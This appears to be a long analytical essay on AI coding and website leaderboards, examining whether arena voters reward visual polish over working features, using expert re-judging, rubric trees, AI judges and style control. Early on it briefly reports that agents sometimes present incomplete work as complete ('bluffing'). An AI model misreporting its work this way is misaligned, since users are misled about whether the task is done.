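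The agent leaderboard is a poor test of whether OpenAI's models make attractive sites while Anthropic's write code that works, though these rankings could suggest that pattern. Its coding sessions include debugging and other work unrelated to websites. Fable 5.2 also ran at a higher effort setting there ("max") than on the web leaderboard ("xHigh"). Looks can raise an agent's score too, since Arena's examples of praise include a user writing "looks great".

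Most of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra also comes from something other than finishing tasks, since it is 174 points ahead on the overall index but only 61 points ahead on task completion. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", so even the task completion score can depend on a user's mistaken belief that the work is finished.

Places mean even less on the text leaderboard, where only 22 points separate first from fifteenth. The first-place model would be expected to win about 53% of battles against the fifteenth. On the web leaderboard, the same two places are 161 points apart, which predicts 72%. Gemini 4 Carbon's drop from first to tenth between the two leaderboards is therefore less dramatic than it looks. IT之家 warns against comparing places across Arena's leaderboards, which seems right for small differences. Larger differences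 do show that a model's website score is a poor guide to its general coding ability, though the reason could be the sites' looks, the tasks, the settings or the users.

### Votes on code with no web page to see

Researchers often compare arena votes with automated tests of code. Weak agreement between them could suggest that voters reward looks, and Copilot Arena helps test that inference because its voters see only code. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code that offers programmers two completions of the code they are writing, each from a different model. Programmers vote by accepting one, pressing Tab for the upper completion or Shift and Tab for the lower. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

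Chi and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with three standard coding benchmarks and found rank correlations of 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes was 0.62. Votes can therefore be almost unrelated to benchmark results even when there is no visual design to influence voters.

Chi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the tasks. The benchmarks rely heavily on short, self-contained problems like those in coding competitions. Such problems made up only 18% of what Copilot Arena's users were working on. The users wrote in 103 programming languages, and half of the users had more than about 1,600 characters of surrounding code. Smaller models tended to do better on the benchmarks than in the votes. Voters could also reward a completion that was slightly wrong but easy to fix, even though it would fail a test.

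Another possible reason is that voters missed defects. The median voter chose in seven seconds, which leaves little time to run either completion. So although Copilot Arena removes the influence of page design, its voters can still miss defects.

Ten models are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.6 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.10 and about 0 to 0.9 for one of 0.62. The true agreement with the benchmarks could be moderate, or even as strong as the agreement with Chatbot Arena.

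When Chi and colleagues compared front-end and back-end work with algorithm problems, 28 of 90 win rates between models differed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Only 6 did when they compared Python with other languages. A model's standing can thus change a good deal between kinds of task even when looks play no part, so similar changes between marketing sites and simulations in Code Arena aren't surprising.

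On *Computer Agent Arena*, people compared 12 AI agents that operate a computer and cast 2,201 votes. Correctness influenced their preferences most, followed by how the agents interacted with people and corrected their own mistakes. Yet some agents ranked in the opposite order on fixed benchmarks. Voters who care mostly about correctness can disagree with a benchmark because the tasks they set differ from the benchmark's and include vague and open-ended ones.

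A gap between website votes and functional test results is therefore weak evidence that voters are biased toward looks if the tests use different requests from the votes. The evidence is much stronger when researchers test the same sites that people voted on, because a different mix of tasks can no longer explain the gap.

### What depends on the rankings

Buyers have reason to care what a website score measures because Arena's web leaderboard compares each model's score with its cost and recommends cheaper alternatives. On December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1,854 at a median cost of $5.46 per task, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Arena recommended as a "daily driver", scored 1,684 at $0.11. With a 170-point lead, Astra would be expected to win 73% of battles against DeepSeek.

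The score alone doesn't show whether most of that gap comes from looks or from features that don't work. A company with its own designers could use the DeepSeek model at a fiftieth of the cost and restyle the pages if the problem is mostly looks, but it might spend its savings on debugging if the problem is broken features.

AI laboratories also use the votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena sells laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, more than three times as much as in December. Customers pay according to how much they use the service, so the revenue isn't guaranteed to recur.

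Investors have valued the company more highly as its sales have grown. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the company received a $150 million investment in January 2026. By October, it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (Arena, 2026).

Arena thus earns money from some of the companies it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that paying customers get better scores. The more direct concern for website rankings is how laboratories use the data. A laboratory that pays to learn what voters like will presumably try to make its next model produce more of it. If voters reward visual polish and overlook broken features, the laboratory has more reason to work on polish.

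Arena has used votes to train image generators. It combined 5 million votes with scores from explicit rubrics, and says this training raised one open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard.

In July 2026, Arena also introduced a leaderboard that accounts for the factual accuracy of answers as well as users' preferences, with adjusted scores for its text and search arenas. An equivalent for websites would account for whether the requested features work, which Arena would have to check itself.

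## Arena votes checked against expert judgment

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, had experts re-judge pairs of sites that people had already voted on in WebDev Arena. The researchers needed trustworthy labels for testing AI judges, and after checking the original votes, they decided that the votes were not good enough.

### Which battles the experts saw

The team started with a public set of WebDev Arena battles and narrowed it in several steps.

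| Step | Battles left |
|---|---|
| Public dataset | 10,501 |
| Drop exact duplicates | 6,730 |
| Drop unsafe, unclear or barely interactive requests | 2,460 |
| Drop pairs in which a screenshot shows a failed site | 1,814 |
| Drop pairs in which a site returns an error code | 1,713 |
| Draw a sample | 700 |
| Drop harmful or failed sites found by hand | 654 |

A language model scored each request from 0 to 10 for how much interaction it called for, and the team dropped everything below 8. In the examples they gave the model, a chess game scores 9, a site selling craft chocolate scores 5, and a request for a "unique and incredibly beautiful design" scores 3. The benchmark therefore leaves out many requests that are mostly about appearance.

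The next two steps removed 747 battles, 30% of those remaining, because a site didn't run. These included the clearest functional failures, on which voters and experts would presumably have agreed, so agreement on the remaining battles probably understates agreement across the whole arena. Some of the dropped sites may have worked for the original voters, though, because Li and colleagues ran every site in their own setup and excluded those that needed unusual code libraries.

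### How often experts and voters agreed

Two experts re-judged 100 of the battles by using the running sites, at first without a rubric.

| Who agreed | Counting ties | Leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and original voter | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Expert and expert | 65.0% | 91.3% |

The 53% agreement rate is less alarming given that the experts matched each other in only 65% of battles. People choosing at random among the three possible outcomes, in realistic proportions, would agree a little over a third of the time. The experts disagreed mostly about whether to call a tie.

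The figures without ties are more informative but come from few battles. Experts and voters agreed on 53 battles, counting ties, so both can have picked a winner in at most 68. The 77.4% agreement between them therefore has a margin of error of at least ten points. As a rough model, suppose that each expert sometimes departs at random from the verdict experts would settle on after more thought. The 91.3% agreement between experts then implies that each expert gives that verdict about 95% of the time, and the 77.4% implies that voters who pick a winner give it about 80% of the time.

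When voters agree with experts in 80% of battles, the effect on the ranking depends on whether the other 20% favour one model. Suppose experts split 100 battles evenly between two models and voters overrule them in 20. If the errors are random, about ten go each way and the models stay level. If all 20 favour the model with the prettier sites, it wins 70 battles to 30 and leads by 147 points.

Random errors shrink the gaps between models, but they rarely change the order if there are enough votes. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human annotations in only 34.2% of 15,698 web-development battles, yet its ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.905 with the human ranking. A second judge agreed more often, in 40.4% of battles, but its ranking had a lower correlation with the human one (0.81). Eight models of very different strength are easy to put in order,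 so these correlations might not hold for closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard.

Voters and outside judges also disagree about code with no web page to look at. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, had annotators re-judge 30 votes in each of three settings. The annotators' majority choice matched the original user's in 83.3% of code completions, 70.0% of chat answers about code and 66.7% of code edits, all without ties. With only 30 votes per setting, these figures have margins of error of 13 to 17 points. Still, the 77.4% match on websites is well within the range of these three settings, where visual design plays no part.

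Some of the disagreement may also be the experts' mistake, because they have to guess what the person who typed "build a book review page" had in mind.

### Judging with a rubric tree

Li and colleagues gave the experts rubric trees to make their labels more consistent. A rubric tree breaks a request into broad goals, then smaller ones, until each item at the bottom is a single thing a site either has or lacks. Every tree has three branches: intention (what the user wants overall), static quality (the visible elements) and dynamic behaviour (what happens when someone uses the site). Writing one by hand took about 20 minutes, so the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write most of them. The trees averaged about 30 items, of which 16 were static and 11 dynamic.

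A small tree for the chess game with the handsome walnut board, the missing checkmate rule and the dead button might look like this:

| Branch | Items | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A playable chess game; a choice of playing the computer | 1 of 2 |
| Static quality | Board; pieces; move list; button for the computer opponent | 4 of 4 |
| Dynamic behaviour | Legal moves light up; captures work; the move list updates; the game detects checkmate; the computer replies | 3 of 5 |

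When AI judges graded sites with the trees, the team weighted the three branches 1, 3 and 2. Dividing by 6 gives a score out of 1:

(1 × 1/2 + 3 × 4/4 + 2 × 3/5) / 6 = 0.78

The plain grey board on which everything works scores 1.00 and wins. The walnut adds no points because these items cover only whether the board and pieces are there, not whether they are beautiful. But half of the weight is on what a judge can see without pressing anything. Leaving out one of the four visible elements would lower the score by 0.125 in the static branch, almost as much as the 0.133 lost to the two broken functions in the dynamic branch.

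Two experts agreed 92.0% of the time on 50 battles with handwritten trees, or 95.5% excluding ties. With Gemini's trees, they agreed 90.0% of the time, or 95.1% excluding ties. In a later check on a sample of the final labels, agreement was 89.7%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from ties. Agreement without ties rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%, so the trees mainly helped experts decide when two sites were equally good. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate, because two people with the same checklist will overlook the same things, such as a requirement that Gemini left out of it.

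### Did looks cause the disagreements?

Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch between votes and expert judgments to users' differing standards, the lack of a second opinion, and the "both bad" option, which can hide a clear difference in quality between two poor sites. They don't break the disagreements down by cause or report how often the voter picked the better-looking site.

Anyone could test this fairly cheaply, because the original votes are public too. New participants would look at screenshots of each pair and say which site looks better. If looks sway voters, they should reject the experts' choice more often when it is the plainer site. Of the 654 final labels, 545 have a clear winner, which is enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in most cases.

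Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because the experts weren't neutral between looks and function. For the rubric stage, they had guidelines to put working features ahead of aesthetics unless the request was mainly about design, and to use aesthetics to choose between two well-built sites. A voter who only wanted a mock-up could therefore disagree with the experts without being wrong.

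A newer study suggests that voters' choices may have a lot to do with what they see first. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict votes on browser games from Code Arena. Using only the opening image, the model predicted 64.4% of votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With 26 images of an AI agent playing the game, it predicted 69.3%. The opening image alone therefore gave the model about three quarters of the advantage over guessing that it had with the 26 images.

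A strong AI model probably makes games that both look and play better, so a good opening screen is also a sign that the game works. A prediction from the first image can be right even when the voter chose entirely by how the game played. Correct predictions therefore don't establish that looks decide three quarters of votes.

### AI judges against the expert labels

Li and colleagues tested 17 language models on the 654 expert labels. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agreed with 70.3% of them when it compared the two sites side by side, whereas human judges agreed with 84.6%. Excluding the battles that experts had called ties raised GPT-4.1's agreement to 83.5%. These results are from 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared.

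Code helped the models more than screenshots did. GPT-4.1 matched 60.6% of the experts' labels when given only screenshots and 69.6% when given only code. Adding screenshots to the code raised agreement by less than a percentage point. Screenshots alone still revealed a good deal about which site the experts preferred, since always guessing the most common label would have scored 42%. This is understandable because a screenshot immediately shows faults such as a missing panel or a half-empty page.

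The team also tried an agent, UI-TARS-1.5, which operates a site with mouse and keyboard. It worked through the items in the rubric tree, taking 5 to 15 steps for each interactive task, and agreed with only 60.6% of the labels. Part of the shortfall came from grading each site separately, since GPT-4.1 did no better (60.9%) when it also graded sites one at a time. Using the sites evidently didn't give the agent the advantage it should have.

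A second test helps explain why. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write small tasks for generated web pages, such as clicking a tab and checking that the right view opens. People tried 502 of these tasks on the running pages and found that 279 were possible. GPT-4.1 and the agent also judged whether each task was possible, GPT-4.1 by reading the code and the agent by trying the task. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but their published precision and recall imply that they made very different mistakes.

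| Judge | Broken features passed as working | Working features reported as broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | about 43% | 10% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the site | about 19% | about 30% |

GPT-4.1 tended to rate a feature as working if code had been written for it. The agent caught more of the faults but counted its own failures as site faults, as when it couldn't find a "regenerate" button that was on the screen. Both could also be too literal. When a rubric required a star rating labelled "Demonstration" and the site called it "Presentation", a person accepted the label, but GPT-4.1 and the agent rejected it.

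Among the impossible tasks, 36% involved an element that was on the page but didn't work, such as a text field that couldn't be edited. Another 31% involved a missing element. A voter might notice a missing element by looking at the page, but would have to try a broken one to discover that it didn't work.

Combining the agent's and the language model's judgments slightly raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts under rubric grading, from 65.0% to 66.2%. An interactive feature counted as working if either one marked it as working.

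Later results on the same benchmark are no higher. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 65.0% to 68.7% by having it compare the sites criterion by criterion, with added guidance on what people prefer. That model also dates from 2025, so today's best models may do considerably better.

Agents that use the sites have begun to help models predict newer votes. Chi, Hsu and colleagues took 6,858 Code Arena battles from July 2026, keeping only those in which both sites built successfully and the voter picked a winner and spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a recording of an agent using each site. GPT 5.6 Luna's predictions did not improve with either addition.

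Across the four judging setups in that study, recordings improved on screenshots most for simulations (by 2.8 points on average) and games (by 1.7 points). This is mild evidence that voters who stay for at least a minute respond to how a site behaves. However, some of that behaviour is visual, since a recording also shows whether the animation is smooth.

AI judges agree more often with reviewed labels than with raw votes. GPT-4.1 matched 83.5% of the decisive expert labels, and *WebCraftBench* (2026) reports a match on 168 of 197 pairs after annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), where two people labelled each item and a third settled disagreements, the AI judge matched 83.5% of 726 pass-or-fail verdicts and 13 of 15 comparisons between sites. Even newer models matched only 65% to 70% of the raw July votes.

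The gap may exist because review removes careless votes. Or reviewers and AI judges may work from similar lists of requirements, and so agree with each other more than either agrees with a visitor who simply likes one site better. If so, correcting votes makes them a better measure of how well a site meets its requirements but a worse record of what users wanted. The size of the gap is only approximate because the studies used different sites and judges.

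### How people and AI judges weigh criteria

Mittal and colleagues built a method called TRACE to find which qualities matter more to people than to AI judges. They used about 500 votes from each of their three settings. For each pair of answers, a language model marked which was better, or whether they were equal, on about ten criteria such as clarity or error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to people's choices and a separate one to the choices of each of 13 AI judges, and compared the weights of the criteria.

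In code completion, AI judges gave more weight than programmers did to correct function and logic, and less to clarity. The gap on function was 0.57 for GPT-5, so being better on function multiplied a completion's odds of winning by a factor about 1.8 times as large with GPT-5 as with a programmer. In chat, AI judges gave more credit for explanations than people did, while people preferred answers that fitted their specific problem.

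In TRACE, which doesn't cover websites, people gave function less weight than an AI judge did, even with no design to distract them. If web voters do the same, attractive pages aren't the only possible cause. The measure of function is also imperfect, because a language model assessed it by reading the code and nobody ran tests.

*CriterAlign* deals with web tasks directly, but it relies on a language model to infer people's reasons for their votes. Li, Cvejić and colleagues showed the model a fifth of BigCodeArena's votes, each with the pair of answers, the human's verdict and the human's ratings of aspects such as correctness and design. For each vote, the model wrote a paragraph on why the person had probably voted that way. Another model compared these inferred reasons with an AI judge's reasons and condensed the differences into guidance for future judging, some of it general and some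 specific to categories such as web development.

Any claim in such guidance that people put visual correctness and interactivity first on web tasks is therefore a language model's inference, and the model's instructions may have influenced it. The instructions listed "visual layout, interactivity, responsiveness" as things to consider for web tasks, and included "humans prioritize visual correctness over code structure for web tasks" as an example of a suitably specific finding.

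The guidance helps predict votes. On BigCodeArena's data, the full method with guidance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 66.3%, and removing the guidance for specific categories lowered it to 64.6%. On WebDevJudge, adding guidance to the full method gained only 0.7 points, or about five battles out of 654. These gains suggest that some of the guidance is right, but they don't show which part.

Even if the claim about visual correctness is right, it doesn't show a bias toward looks. Visual correctness means that the page displays what it should, so a chessboard with pieces on the wrong squares would fail however attractive it looked. The example in the instructions contrasts visual correctness with code structure, which most visitors never see, not with working features.

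## Asking separately about looks and function

The simplest way to find out whether people voted for looks or function is to ask them. A platform could keep its usual question, also ask which site looks better and which works better, and publish a score for each question. Several projects have tried parts of this, but none of those below has reported people's votes on both looks and function for the same websites.

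### Five optional questions on BigCodeArena

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform that came closest to asking separately about looks and function. BigCodeArena runs the code that two anonymous models write and shows both results at the same time, so the faster model gains no advantage. Besides the overall vote, users could compare the two answers on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. The platform collected 14,123 conversations in five months, and the team kept 4,731 that had an overall vote, at least two rounds of requests, and code that ran.

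The extra votes could show directly how much looks matter, but Zhuo and colleagues report only the overall results. They don't report how many voters answered each optional question, how well each answer predicted the overall vote, or how often a voter preferred one site's interface and the other's correctness. BigCode, the open research project behind the platform, lists only the four overall choices in its documentation. The team has released its preference data, and the CriterAlign researchers had ratings of correctness and design, so others may be able to do this analysis.

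The most useful votes would be those in which the two answers conflict, because when one site wins on both correctness and design, either could explain its overall win. About 36% of the platform's prompts concern the web, which would be about 1,700 of the 4,731 votes. If a third of those voters answered both questions and their answers conflicted 15% of the time, there would be about 85 useful votes. The share of these going to the better-looking site would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference for looks or function but not a mild one.

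It's also unclear how much voters knew about correctness when they answered. In 5,557 recorded sessions with the generated interfaces, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Sessions with React apps averaged about six clicks. A voter may have opened several sessions before voting, so the total time could be longer. Still, someone who clicks six times in a chess game will see whether the pieces move but probably won't learn whether the game detects checkmate.

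The overall votes do hold up fairly well against expert judgment. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of them, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues also give kappa coefficients, which correct for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

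The coefficients are 0.61, 0.72 and 0.67, which imply chance agreement of about 50% in each case. That rate would be expected with two possible outcomes, so these figures probably leave out ties. The comparable agreement rates for WebDev Arena were 77.4% between experts and voters and 91.3% between experts.

On BigCodeArena, voters matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. This is evidence that the voters weren't unusually careless. It doesn't rule out a bias toward looks, because the experts gave only an overall preference too, and an attractive page may sway them as well. Also, most of the platform's tasks weren't websites.

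The team built a benchmark called BigCodeReward from the same 4,731 votes. Fifteen AI judges predicted each vote twice, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as logs and screenshots. For the seven commercial judges, the results raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points on web tasks and 9.2 points on problem-solving tasks. The small gain on web tasks is weak evidence that looks did not decide most web votes. Seeing the page might have helped more if they had, but the judges saw only the opening screen, were told to put the requested features first, and could infer some of the styling from the code.

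A third project by the team, AutoCodeArena, replaces voters with an AI judge. The team tells the judge that "UI and UX are the most important factors" for web development, but that correctness and efficiency come first for problem solving. If the judge favours attractive websites, that is partly because of these instructions. Its web ranking can't be used to find out what people prefer.

### Asking designers

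Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) designed *UI-Bench* to measure visual craft alone. They compared ten commercial tools, including Lovable, Replit and Figma Make, that turn a written request into a website or app. GPT-5 wrote 30 client briefs in five categories, such as portfolios and online shops. A third called for apps that save data. Each tool built one site for each brief, 300 in all.

The judges were 194 invited professionals, mostly designers, web developers and researchers, who cast 4,075 votes. They had to view both pages in full, without knowing which tools made them, and answer "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They could not choose a tie. Jung and colleagues rated the tools with TrueSkill, which is related to the Bradley–Terry model and tracks how uncertain each rating is. Every tool started at 25 points on every brief and moved up or down with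 each vote. Its final score was its average over the 30 briefs.

Orchids came first with 30.12 points and won 67.5% of its matches. Figma Make was second with 27.46 points and 57.1%, and Replit was last with 20.95 points and 38.9%. Each tool took part in about 815 matches, so the ten-point difference in win rate between the top two is hard to attribute to chance, but the 95% intervals for their ratings overlap, so first place is still in some doubt. Figma Make also worked from shortened briefs, because it accepted no more than 500 characters.

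UI-Bench probably measures looks plus whatever the experts noticed about function, so its ranking is harder to interpret than its label suggests. Asking which site looks better would have been narrower, because a professional asked what to deliver to a client would presumably reject a shop whose basket doesn't work, however good it looks. Jung and colleagues observe that the top tools produced more working controls and fewer broken states. They gave each tool a second attempt and up to two rounds of repairs when a page wouldn't display, so the judges never saw the worst failures.

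The results apply to the tools as they were in late August 2025, not to the models behind them. Jung and colleagues think that several of the ten tools use the same underlying models, and attribute the differences between tools to factors such as templates, instructions and image libraries. If they are right, a model's low score for looks may be due as much to the setup around it as to the model itself.

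UI-Bench has no human-made sites, so it can't show whether any tool reached a professional standard. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) includes them and uses real briefs from a freelance marketplace. In its blind votes, an unreleased system called Gestalt came first with a score of 1931, the human designs second with 1739, and Claude Fable 5.2 third with 1713. The 26-point gap between the human designs and Fable implies that people would choose the human design only about 54% of the time. Contra Labs also publishes a design critique score and a "slop" score, but these assess design in more detail and don't test function.

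### A crowd that knows it is judging design

Design Arena ranks models by public vote. DesignArena's *Methodology* describes the platform as a way to explore whether AI can exhibit taste. Four models, A to D, respond to a user's request. The user compares A with B and C with D, then the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. A fifth comparison, presumably between the two models left in the middle, completes the order from first to fourth.

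All five votes go into a Bradley–Terry fit with equal weight. Design Arena switched to that model in October 2025 after finding an oversight in its earlier Elo system. Every site appears in at least two battles, so voters get a second chance to find a fault. But five votes by one person on one request carry less information than five votes by different people. For example, a voter who loves dark backgrounds can give a dark site two wins for that reason alone.

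Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, copied the platform's standings on November 20 from a leaderboard that combines all the categories in which models work as agents, not just websites. Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1,442 points, 47 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, a lead large enough to win about 57% of battles between them. The next three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen4-Max) were within 8 points of one another and practically tied. Five of the top seven also appear near the top of Code Arena's December 4 list for standalone web pages.

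| Model | Design Arena | Code Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st | 5th |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2nd | 4th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3rd | 6th |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4th | 3rd |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7th | 1st |

Among these five, the two orders are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.7. But with only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time.

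Arena and Design Arena may have agreed fairly well in mid-November, before the date of the Code Arena standings in the table. In the week of November 9 to 15, IT之家 described Anthropic as still leading Arena's front-end leaderboard, and a few days later an Anthropic model was also in first place on Design Arena.

Qwen4-Max's rank also varies between leaderboards. It was fifth on Design Arena, while IT之家 reported that it entered Arena's agent leaderboard in 18th place the same week. It may be better at design than at other work, though the two leaderboards cover different tasks and models.

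Comparing Design Arena's rankings with Code Arena's wouldn't establish whether Code Arena's voters choose by looks or function. The rankings could match closely even if those voters reward function, because Design Arena's users also simply pick the better of two results and may well mark down a game that doesn't respond. The strongest models may also lead on both qualities. A large gap could come from differences in the platforms' requests, users or model effort settings.

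The comparison would mean much more if both crowds judged the same sites. A platform could show each pair of sites to two random groups of voters, asking one which site looks better and the other which site they would rather have. Suppose the better-looking site has a known fault. If both groups choose that site equally often, the fault has no visible effect on the second group's votes, either because they haven't found it or because they don't mind it.

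### What people say they value

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general priorities rather than their judgments of particular websites. Their benchmark, *WebCoderBench*, scores generated sites automatically on 24 measures in nine groups. To decide how much each should count, the team ran an internal survey through a company it works with. Participants ranked the nine groups by importance, then the measures within each group.

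The team turned the rankings into weights with a Borda count, which gives an item more points the higher a person ranks it. The published weights fit a scale from eight points for first place down to zero for last, so nine equally valued groups would get 11.1% each, and a group that everyone ranked first would get 22.2%. The weights can also be converted back into average ranks.

| Group of measures | Weight | Average place out of nine |
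|---|---|---|
| Has the requested functions | 13.8% | 4.0 |
| Has the requested content | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| Content quality | 12.1% | 4.6 |
| Code quality | 12.0% | 4.7 |
| Performance | 11.5% | 4.9 |
| Accessibility and compatibility | 9.9% | 5.4 |
| Has the requested appearance | 9.7% | 5.5 |
| Maintainability | 9.6% | 5.5 |
| Visual quality | 9.0% | 5.8 |

People said they cared most about requested functions and least about visual quality, but the difference was fairly small, at less than two places out of nine on average. Product managers felt more strongly, giving functions 17.3% and visual quality 7.5%. Designers put visual quality first, with 20.8%, though only two took part.

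The sample is a bigger problem. The survey received 899 responses, and Liu and colleagues kept only the 141 that took more than two minutes. That seems sensible, since nobody can thoughtfully rank 24 measures much faster, but it means the weights come from 16% of respondents. This group includes 39 operations staff and 22 legal staff, who may have little in common with someone who visits an arena to make a game. People who take their time over a questionnaire may also be the ones who would test a site properly.

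Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. The questionnaire measures stated preferences, and arena votes measure revealed ones. If voters say that function matters most and then choose the prettier site, they may be giving the answer that sounds more responsible. Or they may mean what they say but seldom notice a difference in function, so they base most of their votes on looks.

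For that reason, the questionnaire can't show whether arena voters are biased. It gives some support to publishing a separate function score, since six of the seven job groups gave requested functions more weight than visual quality. The contrast between the product managers and the designers also suggests that an average weight is less useful to any one reader than two scores they could weight themselves.

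### Getting a useful answer from voters

The main difficulty with a separate question about function is still the halo effect, since one impression of a site can influence both answers. If the answers about looks and function nearly always agree, the halo effect might be the cause, or good models might do both well. To find out which, a platform would need to compare the answers with something that styling can't affect, such as a record of which features the voter tried or a functional test of the same site.

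Making the questions optional can also skew the results, because the people who answer may be those who tested the sites most. Suppose one of two sites has a hidden fault, and 200 of 1,000 voters answer the question about function. Of those 200, 60% found the fault, compared with 10% of the other 800. If everyone who found it names the working site and the rest split evenly between the two sites, the working site gets 80% of the answers. It would have got 60% if all 1,000 had answered.

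In one sense the 80% is the better figure, because it comes from people who knew more. But if a platform compared it with the overall vote of all 1,000 people, voters would seem to have known the site was broken and not cared, when most of them never found out.

Requiring answers avoids this but reduces the number of votes, since some people will leave when they see a longer form. That matters because a score for function needs as much data as any other. For two evenly matched models, 1,000 answers give a margin of error of about 22 rating points, while 100 answers give about 68. If only a tenth of voters answered an optional question, the platform would need 10,000 battles to match the precision of 1,000 ordinary votes.

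A reasonable compromise is to ask each voter one extra question, chosen at random, about either which site looks better or which works better. The form stays short, and nobody's answer about looks can influence their answer about function, though the site's polish still can. Because no voter answers both questions, arenas could detect conflicts between the two only by showing the same pair to several people, which they could do for a small sample of pairs.

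The question about function should also let voters say that they didn't test enough to know. Otherwise, people who only glanced at both pages have to guess, and the better-looking page is an easy guess. The option would also tell the platform roughly how many votes come from people who say they don't know which site works.

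## Adjusting scores statistically for appearance

Arenas can also try to separate looks from function using the votes they already have. Style control adds measures of presentation to the Bradley–Terry fit, which then estimates how models would compare if their outputs were presented alike. Chatbot Arena introduced it for chat answers in 2024, and other arenas have since copied it. Nobody seems to have applied it to a website leaderboard, where it would be much harder to do well.

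### Style control on chat answers

LMSYS, the research group then behind Chatbot Arena, first published the method in *Does style matter?* in August 2024. The group was puzzled that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

LMSYS counted four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each battle and each feature, it then calculated a relative difference:

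(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

A 20-token difference in length is 0.02 on this measure for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. To make features comparable, LMSYS rescaled the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers on the platform.

The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the models' strengths, a and b:

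P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

The software estimates the strengths and the four coefficients, g₁ to g₄, together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The strengths therefore describe contests between answers that match in length and formatting.

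The coefficients are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 rating points. LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one unit longer wins 56% of the time (odds of 1.28 to 1), as if its model were rated 43 points higher. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) each equal about five points or less.

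These coefficients depend on which other features the fit includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The rankings also depended on the choice of features.

| Model | Rank without style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
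| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS cautioned that its analysis was observational. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be correct. If so, adjusting for length removes some of the credit for correctness. LMSYS wanted to run randomised trials to settle this.

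Style control became the default view of Arena's text leaderboard in May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*.

Other arenas have had to decide what counts as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat arena that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Slower answers tended to win, and Scale AI suspects a sort of halo effect in which voters took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to third.

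Andy Liu (2026) tried to predict about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 11 features of style and tone, ignoring what the answers said. The predictions ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Between models of nearly equal strength, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions from the models' overall win rates. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched seems too strong, because 58.5% isn't far above guessing and the longer of two answers may also be more complete. But the results do suggest that presentation matters most, relative to other factors, among the closely ranked models at the top.

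### Estimates from Compar:IA and RSI Arena

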